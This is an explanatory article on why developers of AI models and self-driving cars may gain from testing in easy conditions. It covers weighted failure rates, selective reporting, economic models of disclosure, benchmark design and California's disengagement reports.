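# Incentives for AI developers to avoid hard evaluation conditions

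## What makes a test easy or hard

Companies that build AI systems test them and, in most cases, decide how. A maker of self-driving cars picks the streets its test cars drive on. A maker of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, picks the questions a model must answer and decides how long outsiders may spend trying to make it misbehave. Customers, investors and regulators read the results, often next to a competitor's. Every system fails more often in some conditions than in others, so picking easier conditions improves a developer's results without improving its system. This gives developers a reason to avoid hard conditions, whether or not they act on it.

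Test conditions are everything about a test that affects how often the system fails, including the place, weather, task, attacker, time allowed and software settings. Hard conditions are those in which the system fails more often than average, provided they occur in use or an adversary could create them.

### A failure rate is a weighted average

Suppose a tester sorts everything that happened in a test into kinds of condition, say dry roads and wet roads. The failure rate for the whole test is then a sum:

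measured failure rate = s₁ × f₁ + s₂ × f₂ + … + sₙ × fₙ

Each s is the share of the test conducted under one kind of condition, and each f is the system's failure rate in that condition. The shares add up to 1 and together make up the test mix. The failure rates depend on the system, while the test mix depends on whoever planned the test.

Engineers used this sum for ordinary software long before chatbots existed. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, writes the probability of failure as a sum over everything users may ask of a system, with each demand weighted by how often it comes up. The weights that describe real use are called the operational profile. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, apply the idea to language models, with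 weights for coding, reading and other types of task. How to sort the conditions is a matter of judgement. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) sorts them by features that predict difficulty, such as the type of task and the evidence available. That seems right, since groups that still mix easy and hard conditions have the same problem as the unsorted set.

In an invented example, driving system A fails once in 10,000 miles in easy conditions and once in 500 miles in hard ones. Its developer tests it on 95% easy miles and 5% hard ones, so it fails at a rate of 0.95 × 1/10,000 + 0.05 × 1/500 = 0.000195 per mile, or once in about 5,100 miles. On 30% easy miles and 70% hard ones, A would fail at a rate of 0.30 × 1/10,000 + 0.70 × 1/500 = 0.00143 per mile, or once in about 700 miles. System B is better than A because it fails half as often in both easy and hard conditions. But B's developer tests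 it on the mix with 30% easy miles, where it fails once in about 1,400 miles. A reader who sees only the two headline figures will pick A.

| | 95% easy miles | 30% easy miles |
|---|---|---|
| System A | one failure in about 5,100 miles | one failure in about 700 miles |
| System B | one failure in about 10,300 miles | one failure in about 1,400 miles |

Even in A's easy test, the hard miles produce slightly more than half of the failures, although they make up only 5% of the distance. Small changes in their share therefore change the result considerably. With 10% hard miles, A's figure drops from 5,100 miles to about 3,400. The correct calculation averages failures per mile. Averaging miles per failure instead (0.95 × 10,000 + 0.05 × 500) gives 9,525 miles, nearly twice the true figure.

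A fair comparison evaluates both systems on the same reference mix of conditions, which someone other than the developer has fixed in advance. On a mix with 80% easy miles, A fails once in about 2,100 miles and B once in about 4,200. Similarly, epidemiologists compare illness in a young population and an old one by applying each population's rates for each age group to one standard population.

The developers need not drive the reference mix themselves. If each publishes its miles and failures separately for easy and hard conditions, anyone can use the reference shares to calculate its failure rate for that mix. Zhao notes that testers can run failure-prone cases more often than they occur in use and correct for this by reweighting. In 100,000 miles, the mix with 70% hard miles would give A about 140 failures from which to estimate its failure rate in hard conditions, while the mix with 5%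 would give about ten. The 70% mix would make the estimate for easy conditions less precise, since it would rest on three failures instead of nine or ten. Reweighting is impossible if a developer publishes only a pooled figure or if its system never drove in one of the conditions.

Real driving conditions can differ widely in difficulty. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes its crash rates beside those of human drivers, with its own mileage up to June 2026. Human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. If a company tested a car in Phoenix and compared it with San Francisco's drivers, a car that drove only as well as Phoenix's drivers would appear to cut injury crashes by 71%. Waymo avoids this by reweighting the human figures toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which makes the comparison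 with drivers in those places fairer. The comparison doesn't show how the cars perform in snow, because Waymo's cities get almost none. Waymo also has not been able to adjust for time of day, because the human mileage figures are yearly averages.

The same data show that how hard a condition is depends on the system being tested. Human drivers have injury crashes 3.4 times as often in San Francisco as in Phoenix, but Waymo's cars have them only 1.2 times as often (0.67 and 0.56 per million miles). Difficulty also depends on which failures one counts. Waymo's cars have 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco and 71% fewer in Phoenix. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, instead counts the crashes from 2021 to 2024 that a person would normally report to the police. By that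 count, Waymo's cars had 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. The institute's overall figure of 68% fewer is an average across cities, so it would have been different if Waymo had sent more of its cars to one city or the other.

In the invented example, B wins on every reference mix because it is better in both conditions. With real systems, the winner often depends on the mix. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues gave several models two reading tests, one with yes-or-no questions about short passages and one with multiple-choice questions at high-school level. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on the first and 55.2% on the second, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.0% and 84.0%. Newer models have since replaced both. GPT-4o ranks higher only if yes-or-no questions make up more than about 97% of the mix. Because the mix decides the ranking here, there is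 good reason not to let either company choose it.

### Four choices that set the mix

The most visible choice is where to test. California has required companies to report disengagements, events in which a self-driving test car leaves autonomous mode because of a failure or for safety. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that disengagement rates reflect the routes and surroundings each company selected as well as the behaviour of its cars. For a language model, the equivalent choice is which tasks, languages and subjects to test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, describes a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday American culture and 12% of those about Ethiopian culture.

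Developers usually put such questions to a model using a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI models. The word comes from land surveying, where a bench mark was a groove that served as the reference point for measuring heights (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*). Every model that takes a benchmark gets the same mix of questions, but the developer still chooses which benchmarks to run.

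A developer also decides who may attack the system. A red team is a group of people or programs that tries to make a system fail or cause harm so that the developer can fix the weaknesses it finds. People use the term loosely. The glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* from NIST, the US standards agency, defines it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities", which covers both a month of work by specialists and an afternoon of scripted prompts. *How to Improve AI Red Teaming*, from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, calls the definition "fuzzier" in AI than elsewhere, and according to *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), the more automated versions blur into benchmarking. A reader therefore learns little from "we red-teamed the model" unless the developer also states what the team could test, with what access, for how long and against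 which threats. Any kind of attack that the developer rules out has a share of zero in the test mix.

Developers also choose which results to publish. They commonly release a new language model with a system card (or model card), a document that describes the model's tests, risks and limits. A developer can run several tests and include only some of the results in the card, which is called selective reporting. For the reader, this has the same effect as not running the other tests. Outsiders cannot always run the missing tests themselves. Eriksson and colleagues cite an analysis of 24 prominent language-model benchmarks, of which only four came with scripts for replicating the results.

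The least visible choice is the settings: the wording of the prompt, the computing time, the tools and the number of attempts. Zhao cites an experiment in which formatting changes that didn't alter the meaning of the questions shifted one model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. More computing time also raises scores in mathematics and science, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates with a model called s1. Generous settings make a model look better on tests of useful abilities. But on tests of dangerous abilities, such as helping to build a weapon, a low score is the good result, so a developer can make its model look safer by putting little effort into elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do.

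Making a test easy differs from fabricating results. An outsider who repeats the test will get a different result if the developer fabricated the original, but the same result if the developer accurately reported an easy test. Training a model on the test questions is a separate problem. Eriksson and colleagues describe a 2023 check of OpenAI's GPT-4 by two researchers, Narayanan and Kapoor, using problems from a programming contest website. The model regularly solved easy problems that had appeared on the site before 5 September 2021 but none from after that date, which suggests that it had memorised the answers. Repeating the old test would have reproduced the good score, so someone who suspects this contamination needs new questions of the same kind, not a different test mix. Contamination can happen by accident, since developers train models on vast amounts of text from the internet.

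### Hard but irrelevant

A harder test is not always better. A taxi company that drove its cars through a flooded quarry would learn very little about how they perform as taxis. Zhao illustrates this with a study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults would each cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. A test suite full of 5,000-year faults would be very hard to pass, but a developer that passed it would barely have helped its customers.

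Professional exams raise a similar worry. According to Eriksson and colleagues, Narayanan and Kapoor object that lawyers don't spend their days answering bar-exam questions, and that such exams overemphasise what language models are good at. A test can therefore be hard for people, fairly easy for a model, and a poor guide to how well either would do the job.

Frequency is the wrong weight, though, when someone wants the failure to happen. An attacker who learns of a 5,000-year fault may be able to trigger it immediately and repeatedly. In the formula, the attacker chooses the shares and will put all the weight on the worst condition within reach. Zhao therefore treats security as a separate matter that needs its own threat analysis. Which conditions are within reach depends on the attacker. An attack that only works for someone who already controls the developer's servers is hard to resist,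 but it is a poor test of what an ordinary customer could do with a chatbot. People will disagree about which adversaries are plausible, so anyone who calls a red-team test hard should be ready to name the attacker.

### Good reasons to test in easy conditions

For some systems, the first reason to avoid hard real-world tests is the safety of bystanders. *SafeBench* (2022) tested driving algorithms in simulated dangerous traffic scenarios and found that they performed much worse than in benign ones. Discovering that drop on a public road would be reckless. Simulation is cheaper and easier to control, but it does not reproduce the real world exactly, and the researchers think track tests should come before deployment. A developer that follows this order will, for good reason, have only easy results from real roads at some point.

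Tests also differ in cost. Eriksson and colleagues note that developers regard benchmarks as comparatively cheap and quick, and may run them throughout development to get frequent signals of progress. But by one estimate they cite, OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on a single benchmark, ARC-AGI, which is too much to spend every week. A hard test may also be uninformative early in development. Engineers learn little about what to fix from a prototype car that fails at everything in heavy traffic, but on an empty road the same car may fail at only one thing.

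Developers also keep old, easy tests to compare new results with earlier ones. If a company replaces its test with a harder one and the score falls, nobody can tell from the score alone whether the system got worse. Other tests are mostly easy because the system's intended use is mostly easy. Zhao distinguishes tests meant to find faults, which should favour hard and suspicious cases, from acceptance tests, which should resemble the intended use. If 95% of a taxi service's miles really are easy, A's test mix was right for estimating how often its passengers will experience a failure, and the mistake was comparing the result with B's.

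These reasons justify running an easy test, but not making claims about conditions that the test left out. Lin and colleagues recommend that evaluators start from the claim they want to support and then work out what evidence it needs, instead of starting from whatever data exist. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists what an evaluation report should document, including the system version, environment, task, elicitation procedure and success criteria. A developer that writes "we drove on dry suburban roads because the braking software is new, and we claim nothing about rain" has run an easy test without misleading anyone.

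## Working out when an easy test pays the developer

A developer with a good result from an easy test may gain by keeping quiet about the test conditions. In 1981 two economists independently argued that silence gains a seller nothing, because sensible buyers treat it as bad news. If that were always true, developers would publish their test conditions without being required to, and easy tests would fool nobody. Economists have since worked out many of the exceptions to this argument.

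### Why silence should count as bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains the idea with boxes that each hold up to 100 apples. Buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. The seller may leave a box blank but may not lie on a label. If the label reads "at least six apples", buyers conclude that the box holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, they conclude that a blank box is empty. Sellers who foresee this write the true number on the box, even if it is low. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, likewise found that buyers expect any information a salesman withholds to be unfavourable.

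With many sellers, the same thing happens in steps. Golding (1982) describes them in *Disclosure of Product Quality Under Imperfect Information*, a US Federal Trade Commission working paper. In a simplified version, quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and buyers pay what they expect a product to be worth. If no seller discloses its quality, every product sells for the average, 0.5, so sellers with quality above 0.5 do better by disclosing. The products whose quality is still undisclosed then average 0.25, so sellers above 0.25 disclose too. The average falls to 0.125, and this process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst seller has nothing to gain by disclosing.

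Unravelling would also lead developers to disclose test conditions. In the previous section, driving system A failed once in about 5,100 miles on a test mix with 95% easy miles. If its developer published the failure rate but not the mix, buyers who reason like Grossman's would assume the worst, that all the miles were easy and A fails that often even on easy miles. A actually fails only once in 10,000 easy miles, so the developer would do better to publish the mix.

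Grossman assumes that disclosure costs nothing, that someone can check the seller's claim afterwards, and that buyers know the seller has the information. A diamond's weight meets these conditions, but a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer specialist in the world does not, because nobody can say exactly what would make it false. A count of miles driven on each type of road is more like the diamond's weight, at least if an auditor can see the logs, while "we red-teamed the model extensively" is more like the doctor's claim.

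Industries have often acted as if withholding information protected them. Hotz and Xiao (2006), in *Strategic Information Disclosure*, list several that fought disclosure rules, including American used-car dealers in 1976, restaurants in 1998 and hospitals in 2000. If customers had already assumed the worst, these industries would have had little to lose from disclosure. Hotz and Xiao also cite research on Los Angeles County, which required restaurants to display their hygiene grades in the late 1990s. Restaurants' sales then became more sensitive to hygiene, and fewer people went to hospital with food-borne illnesses. The grades must have given customers information they had not inferred from the lack of disclosure.

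### Where the argument fails

Often buyers cannot tell whether the seller has a result to hide. Golding adds this to the model by supposing that a test is inconclusive with probability p. A firm with a bad result can then pretend that it has none, and it will do so whenever its quality is below what buyers expect of an unlabelled product. Solving Golding's equation for that cut-off gives

cut-off = √p / (1 + √p)

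If p is 25%, firms hide results in the bottom third of the quality range. Out of 100 firms, about 25 have no result, and their products average 0.5. Another 25 have a result in the bottom third, and their products average about 0.17. The 50 unlabelled products therefore average about 0.33, the quality at which a firm does equally well by disclosing or staying silent. Even if only 1% of tests are inconclusive, firms can hide results in the bottom 9%, so a few firms with no result to disclose allow many others to stay silent.

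The cost of testing is another honest reason for silence. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models firms that must pay to learn how dangerous their products are, and consumers who don't know how much each firm would have to pay. Silence therefore lowers demand only partly, because a silent firm may have found the test too expensive. AI developers can often give this excuse, since some tests cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

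Buyers may also not know which test a seller took if it publishes no result. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) studies a seller that doesn't yet know its product's quality. The seller secretly picks a test, which may give no result, and then decides whether to publish. Suppose buyers expect the seller to use test A and pay for unreported products accordingly, but would pay less for an unreported product if they knew the seller had used test B. When buyers know which test the seller took, both tests earn the same on average, so B must earn more from published results. A seller that secretly switches to B gets this extra money and, if it publishes nothing, still gets the higher price that goes with A. The seller gains by switching whenever such a test exists, so in equilibrium it uses the test for which buyers would pay the least for an unreported product.

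DeMarzo and colleagues prove that among simple pass/fail tests, this one is too easy. In the example with 25% inconclusive tests, the pass mark is 0.33. Products that pass sell for 0.67, the average quality above the mark, and unreported products sell for 0.33. A product with a quality of 0.35 therefore sells for twice as much as unreported products, although its quality is barely above their average. With a higher pass mark, it would go unreported too, and prices would follow quality more closely. Some sellers do pick harder tests, such as sellers who have private reasons to expect a good result, or whose profits rise at an increasing rate as buyers' opinion of them improves.

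All these models assume that buyers draw the right conclusion from silence, but real people often don't. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a game in which a sender could reveal private information to a receiver or withhold it. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers underestimated how bad the withheld news was unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. Senders predicted the receivers' behaviour accurately on average, and how much they withheld depended strongly on those predictions. Someone who compares new AI models for a living may get enough feedback to become suspicious of silence, but a hospital buying its first diagnostic system won't.

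However, Hotz and Xiao model two rival firms and find that even the maker of a high-quality product may prefer not to disclose its quality. Once customers know the quality of both products, they may treat the products as closer substitutes and shop on price, which lowers both firms' profits. An evaluator who assumes the worst about every missing result will therefore sometimes be unfair to a good developer.

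### Choosing how tough a public test to take

When the public can see which test a firm takes, an easier test gives the firm a better chance of passing, but passing a harder one is more impressive. *The Optimal Choice of Pre-Launch Reviewer* (Gill and Sgroi, 2011) models this choice for a firm with no competitors that is about to launch a product. The firm knows whether its product is good or bad but cannot prove it. It picks a public pass/fail test, and customers know how tough the test is. The firm sets its price after the result. A firm with a bad product copies every choice that a firm with a good product makes, because any other choice would reveal that its product is bad. Customers therefore learn nothing from the choice of test and must rely on the result.

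In this model, expertise is the gap between a good product's chance of passing and a bad one's. The gap is the same for every test on offer, but a tougher test fails more products of both kinds. Suppose the gap is 50 percentage points, a good product is worth $1 to every customer and a bad one nothing, and all customers start with the same belief about whether the product is good. The table shows what a firm with a good product can charge after a pass and its average earnings across passes and fails.

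| | Soft test | Medium test | Tough test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good product passes | 100% | 75% | 50% |
| Bad product passes | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Price after a pass, if customers start at 30% | 46 cents | 56 cents | $1 |
| Average revenue, if customers start at 30% | 46 cents | 45 cents | 59 cents |
| Price after a pass, if customers start at 70% | 82 cents | 88 cents | $1 |
| Average revenue, if customers start at 70% | 82 cents | 77 cents | 77 cents |

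If customers are 30% confident that the product is good, the firm should take the tough test. If they are 70% confident, it should take the soft one. The medium test is never best. Each step up in toughness lowers the chance of passing by the same 25 points, but the price after a pass rises by 10 cents on the first step and by 44 cents on the second (with 30% confidence). Revenue plotted against toughness is therefore convex, meaning that it curves upward like a bowl, and the highest point of a bowl is on its rim. With π for customers' starting belief, κ for the gap and τ for the chance that a good product fails, the formula is

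average revenue = (1 − τ)²π / (1 − τ − κ(1 − π)) + τ²π / (τ + κ(1 − π))

The first term is the chance of a pass times the price after a pass, and the second is the chance of a fail times the price after a fail. Gill and Sgroi prove that both terms, and therefore their sum, are convex in τ. They also prove the same result for customers who hold different private beliefs.

This result depends on the firm being able to change its price after the test. It can charge much more if it passes a tough test, and if it fails, it can cut its price and still sell, because customers know that many good products fail such tests. In this model, a firm with a good product does better with any test than with none, which would earn it only 30 or 70 cents.

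When customers have almost no information of their own, the developer does best with the toughest test if customers initially think the product is less than 50% likely to be good, and with the softest test if they think it is more than 50% likely. Good private information favours the softest test, because customers who have it already tend to think well of a good product, so passing a tough test could not raise their opinion much.

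Gill and Sgroi illustrate this with two Microsoft launches. For Windows 7 in 2009, Microsoft gave the first outside preview to a blogger known for liking its products. Windows 7 was an update of a system that most people knew. For the PC version of the game Halo in 2003, Microsoft invited GameSpy, a review site that had put the original on its list of the 25 most overrated games of all time. PC owners knew little about the new version, which came from a different studio. Both cases fit the model, but they are only two, and Gill and Sgroi picked them to illustrate it.

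The model applies less well when customers don't know how hard a test was. If a developer announces that its AI system survived red-teaming without stating the scope, customers can't tell whether the test was hard. A developer that chose a hard test then runs a higher risk of failing but can't charge more for passing.

### The same choice at a fixed price

A developer can't always adjust its price to a test result. A chatbot subscription may cost the same whatever reviewers write, and a city decides whether to admit a driverless taxi service, not how much to pay for it. In an earlier model with fixed prices, Gill and Sgroi found that an only slightly tough test was best, because passing it was just enough to persuade people whose own information about the product was unfavorable.

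A simple example shows how much depends on what customers believe about the product before they see a test result. They buy if they think the product is more likely good than bad. On a soft test, good products pass 95% of the time and bad ones 70%. On a tough test, good products pass 50% of the time and bad ones 5%.

Suppose first that customers give the product a 30% chance of being good. Out of 1,000 such products, 300 are good and 700 are bad. The soft test passes 285 good ones and 490 bad ones, so a pass raises customers' estimate only to 285/775, or 37%, and they still don't buy. The tough test passes 150 good ones and 35 bad ones, so a pass raises their estimate to 150/185, or 81%, which is enough for them to buy. The developer can therefore sell this product only by using the tough test, which the product has an 18.5% chance of passing.

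Now suppose that customers start out 60% confident that the product is good. They would buy without any test, so a test can only lose the sale. The soft test passes 850 products out of 1,000, and customers still buy those. A product that fails it has only a 20% chance of being good, so customers don't buy it. The tough test passes just 320, and a product that fails it has a 44% chance of being good, which is also too low. The developer therefore keeps the sale 85% of the time with the soft test, 32% with the tough one, and always with no test, provided that customers don't treat a missing result as a bad sign.

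| Customers' starting belief | Sale with no test | Sale with soft test | Sale with tough test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | never | never | 19% |
| 45% | never | 81% | 25% |
| 60% | always | 85% | 32% |
| 70% | always | 88% | always |

In the last row, at 70%, customers still think the product is more likely good than bad after it fails the tough test (55%), because they know that half of all good products fail it. They would not think so if it failed the soft test. So a well-trusted developer can risk a test that a moderately trusted one has to avoid, as long as everyone knows how hard it is. The exact levels of trust at which this changes depend on the invented pass rates.

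At 60%, the developer's best choice is bad for its customers. If it takes no test, 40% of buyers get a bad product, compared with 33% if it takes the soft test and 6% if it takes the tough one.

If customers do treat silence as a bad sign, so that their belief about an untested product falls from 60% to below 50%, the developer has to take a test. But it will choose the soft one rather than test in hard conditions.

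### Why forced disclosure can reduce testing

The obvious remedy of making developers publish every result can lead them to stop testing, because it covers only the tests they run. *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1984) examines the case in which testing is free, and the example with 60% belief and the soft test shows how this can happen even then. If publication is voluntary, customers assume that every developer has run the free test and that a silent one failed, so a developer has to test to have any chance of selling. If a law requires developers to publish all results and everyone obeys it, customers infer that a developer with nothing to publish has not tested. They still give its product a 60% chance of being good, and they buy. Testing would only put the sale at risk, so the developer stops.

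Polinsky and Shavell show a similar effect when testing costs money. In their model, firms don't know at first how much harm their products do, and the cost of finding out varies from firm to firm. Customers know the range of possible harm but not whether a particular firm has investigated. A firm that has investigated can prove what it found.

Suppose a product is equally likely to do each user no harm or 40 cents' worth of harm. Apart from the harm, customers' valuations of it are spread evenly from nothing to $1, and it costs nothing to make. If customers know the harm, the firm's best profit per potential customer is 25 cents for a harmless product and 9 cents for a harmful one. An untested product, with an expected harm of 20 cents, earns 16 cents. If the firm must publish the test result, testing earns it 17 cents on average, only 1 cent more than it earns without testing.

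Testing is worth more to a firm that may hide a bad result. Suppose that half of all firms test and hide bad results. Customers then expect about 27 cents' worth of harm from the product of a firm that reports no result, and that firm earns about 13.4 cents. A firm that tests has an even chance of earning 25 cents; otherwise it reports nothing and earns the same 13.4 cents. Testing therefore raises its expected earnings by about 5.8 cents. Any firm whose test costs between 1 and 5.8 cents per potential customer will run it only if it may hide a bad result.

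Forced disclosure makes society worse off in some cases but not in others. Customers see the bad results that firms would otherwise hide, but fewer firms run tests, so customers also get less good news. Under strict liability, a firm pays for all the harm its product does, however careful it was. Customers know they will be compensated, so they don't care about the risk, and it makes no difference whether disclosure is voluntary or forced. If a firm pays only when it was careless, the outcome is essentially the same as with no liability, because firms take enough care to avoid paying and customers bear the remaining harm.

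Polinsky and Shavell point out that forced disclosure would not reduce testing if a government could perfectly control which tests firms run. American rules control some of them. Bicycle makers must test their brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers must expose their products to a flame for 30 minutes but need not test whether the smoke is poisonous. Such rules guarantee testing only in the conditions the regulator thought of.

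Firms may also break a disclosure rule. *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2017) begins with Merck, which withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004 after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes. Investigators later found that the company had failed to warn of these dangers before the withdrawal. In the paper's model, a firm can pay for a test that may be inconclusive, and the public can't see whether it did. If the firm publishes no result, an agency examines the product. If the product has a fault, the agency sometimes finds it, and fines the firm if the firm already knew about it.

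Stricter enforcement reduces hiding, but it also reduces testing. Larger expected fines make firms less willing to test with the intention of hiding a bad result. Honest firms test less too, because a product that passes a thorough inspection looks good even if its maker never tested it. Dahm and colleagues call this the confidence effect. This effect can also make hiding more tempting, because a firm that escapes detection profits more from the public's confidence. With the numbers in one of their examples, raising the chance of detection from 50% to 80% raises the smallest fine that deters hiding from about 2.3% to 3.1% of the profit on a product the public is sure is good. The best policy may therefore tolerate some selective reporting.

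In this model, a firm tests honestly only if its profits rise faster and faster as public belief improves, roughly as in the bowl-shaped curve above. If profits rose in a straight line, the firm's possible gain from a good result would on average equal its possible loss from a bad one, so it would have no reason to pay for a test whose result it had to publish.

Some models predict too little testing, but in Golding's, where disclosure is voluntary, firms never test less than is good for society and may test more. Much of what a firm gains by showing that its product is above average is taken from firms that cannot show this, so firms may spend money on tests that mostly move sales around. These papers prove that a disclosure rule can deter testing under stated assumptions, but they don't measure how many tests AI developers would drop. A rule seems most likely to deter expensive, optional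 tests in hard conditions, because a developer can skip them without attracting much suspicion.

### Steering the benchmark itself

Besides choosing among existing tests, a developer can try to influence which new ones are created. Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that AI firms have an incentive to steer benchmark design towards their own strengths. In their model, a benchmark score depends on the weight given to each question, and a firm can put effort into raising the weight of questions that suit its system. The firm gains more from this effort if a good score brings more money or easier regulation, and if the benchmark's designers are easier to influence.

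Esposito and Zhang think that influence over which questions go into a test matters more than openly adjusting the weights. Designers decide which skills to test, which kinds of failure to leave out and when to retire questions. Those decisions can determine which system ranks first, just as the mix of the two reading tests determined whether GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out ahead. Keeping the questions private prevents developers from training on them, but it doesn't remove the influence of whoever chooses them.

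Esposito and Zhang call this favourable design "the normal condition" wherever the makers of a product control or fund its evaluation, but their evidence does not fully support this claim. Their model proves that the incentive exists if designers are open to influence, and their data concern the pay of expert evaluators, not the behaviour of benchmark designers. The paper gives readers good reason to ask who chose the questions and who paid for the work, but does not justify dismissing every industry-funded benchmark.

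### A checklist of circumstances

Testing gives a developer results to publish, but it also reveals faults that the developer can fix before launch. Suppose a hard test costs $2 million and has a 30% chance of revealing a fault that would cost the developer $20 million in use but only $1 million to fix now. The test saves 30% of $19 million, or $5.7 million, on average, so it is worth running even if no customer hears of it. If nine-tenths of the damage fell on other people, the developer would save only 30% of $1 million, or $300,000, and would skip the test. Liability can change that decision by making the developer pay for the damage to others.

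A developer may therefore run hard tests in private and publish easy ones. The circumstances below affect which kind of test benefits the developer, and several usually apply at once. An evaluator can use them to decide where to look more closely, but not to determine whether a particular developer has hidden anything.

A hard test is more likely to pay if:

- customers doubt the product so much that an easy pass would not persuade them;
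- customers can see how hard the test was, and so give more credit for a pass and more forgiveness for a fail;
- the developer has private reasons to expect a pass;
- the developer can learn from a failure in private and fix the fault before launch;
- failures in use are expensive for the developer itself, through liability, recalls or lost customers.

An easy test, or none, is more likely to pay if:

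- customers already lean towards buying but would leave after a failure;
- outsiders cannot tell which tests the developer ran, or whether it ran any;
- buyers rarely find out how their purchases compare with the claims, and so never learn to distrust silence;
- testing is expensive enough to be a believable excuse for a missing result;
- the law requires developers to publish every result but doesn't require any particular test;
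- most of the harm from failures falls on people who cannot make the developer pay;
- the developer, or someone it funds, helps to choose the questions.

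## Judging where and when self-driving cars were tested

The best-known public record of self-driving tests comes from California. Since 2014, the state has required companies that test on its public roads to report each year how far their cars drove and how often they disengaged. A disengagement happens when the software shuts itself off or when the safety driver, an employee behind the wheel, takes over. Companies also describe where and in what circumstances disengagements happened.

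These reports leave out much testing. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) release *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), companies need not include miles driven on private roads, in other states or in simulation. They also do not report on systems that need constant human supervision, such as Tesla's Autopilot, or on cars that run under a deployment permit, which allows commercial service. A company's most developed cars can therefore drop out of the record just as the public starts to ride in them. The DMV warns that the reports are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

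Journalists compared the companies anyway because they had little other information. The table uses figures for the twelve months to November 2017 from Bigelow (2018), *What We Can Learn About Autonomous Progress From California Disengagement Reports*.

| | Test miles in California | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 352,545 | 63 | 5,596 | 4 |
| Cruise | 131,676 | 105 | 1,254 | 21 |
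| Bosch | 1,454 | 598 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Mercedes-Benz | 1,088 | 842 | 1.3 | 0 |

The table puts Waymo about 2,300 times ahead of Bosch, but Bosch had only three cars in California and used them to try out future features in rare and awkward situations. Waymo's figure covers less than a fifth of the nearly two million miles it drove across the country in 2017. Waymo had cut its Californian mileage by 55% while expanding in other states, including Arizona, which required no such reports.

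Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, called comparisons of disengagement rates "worse than meaningless" because they create bad incentives. Smith points out in Stanford CIS's *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports* that a company could look good by registering in California and never testing there. It could look even better by driving a lot of easy freeway miles there and doing its real testing elsewhere.

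Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on self-driving car safety, makes a similar argument in *We should be worried about road testing safety metrics, not disengagements* (2020). A company could collect miles by circling an empty block at 4 a.m. in good weather, which is very different from crossing all 446 of Pittsburgh's bridges in a blizzard. A company that starts driving in rain is making progress, but its disengagement rate, which measures how often the safety driver takes over, will probably get worse that week. Koopman also worries that the metric could make testing more dangerous. If a low rate helps to win the next round of funding, managers may encourage safety drivers to wait a little longer before taking over. In one of his invented cases, a driver lets the car run a red light late at night because nobody is around and the numbers will look better.

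It is harder to say how often companies gave in to these incentives. Fenwick (2020), an American law firm, reports that some companies accused competitors of driving easier miles over time to fake progress, but it doesn't name the accused companies. Koopman explicitly doesn't claim that companies do this on purpose. Companies with good numbers have criticized the metric too. Waymo had the best rate of the big testers in 2017 and later said the metric gave no relevant insight into its technology.

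Even one company's trend is hard to interpret. Cruise went from one disengagement every 395 miles in the first three months of the 2017 period to one every 5,224 miles in the last three. It drove almost entirely in San Francisco, so a change of city cannot explain this thirteenfold improvement. Better software could explain it, but so could quieter streets, different hours or more patient safety drivers. In September and October, Cruise reported more crashes than disengagements, which is possible because another driver can hit a test car whose software is working properly.

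### Cruise in San Francisco, Waymo in Chandler

General Motors' Cruise drove 26% of the test miles that companies reported in California that year and had 21 of the 27 crashes. It had one crash every 6,270 miles, 14 times Waymo's rate. The company blamed this at least partly on the city, where it had driven more than 125,000 of its 131,676 miles.

Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, published figures in 2017 to show how hard San Francisco was to drive in. According to those reported in Government Technology's *SF Traffic May Actually Benefit Self-Driving Car Testing*, cars had to change lanes 772 times per 1,000 miles of autonomous driving in San Francisco, compared with 143 times in the suburbs of Phoenix. They had to use the opposing lane to pass something 422 times in the city and 17 times in the suburbs. DeBord, in *GM is testing its autonomous cars*, quotes Vogt's claim that Cruise's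 cars met challenging situations "up to 46 times more often" than cars in other test areas.

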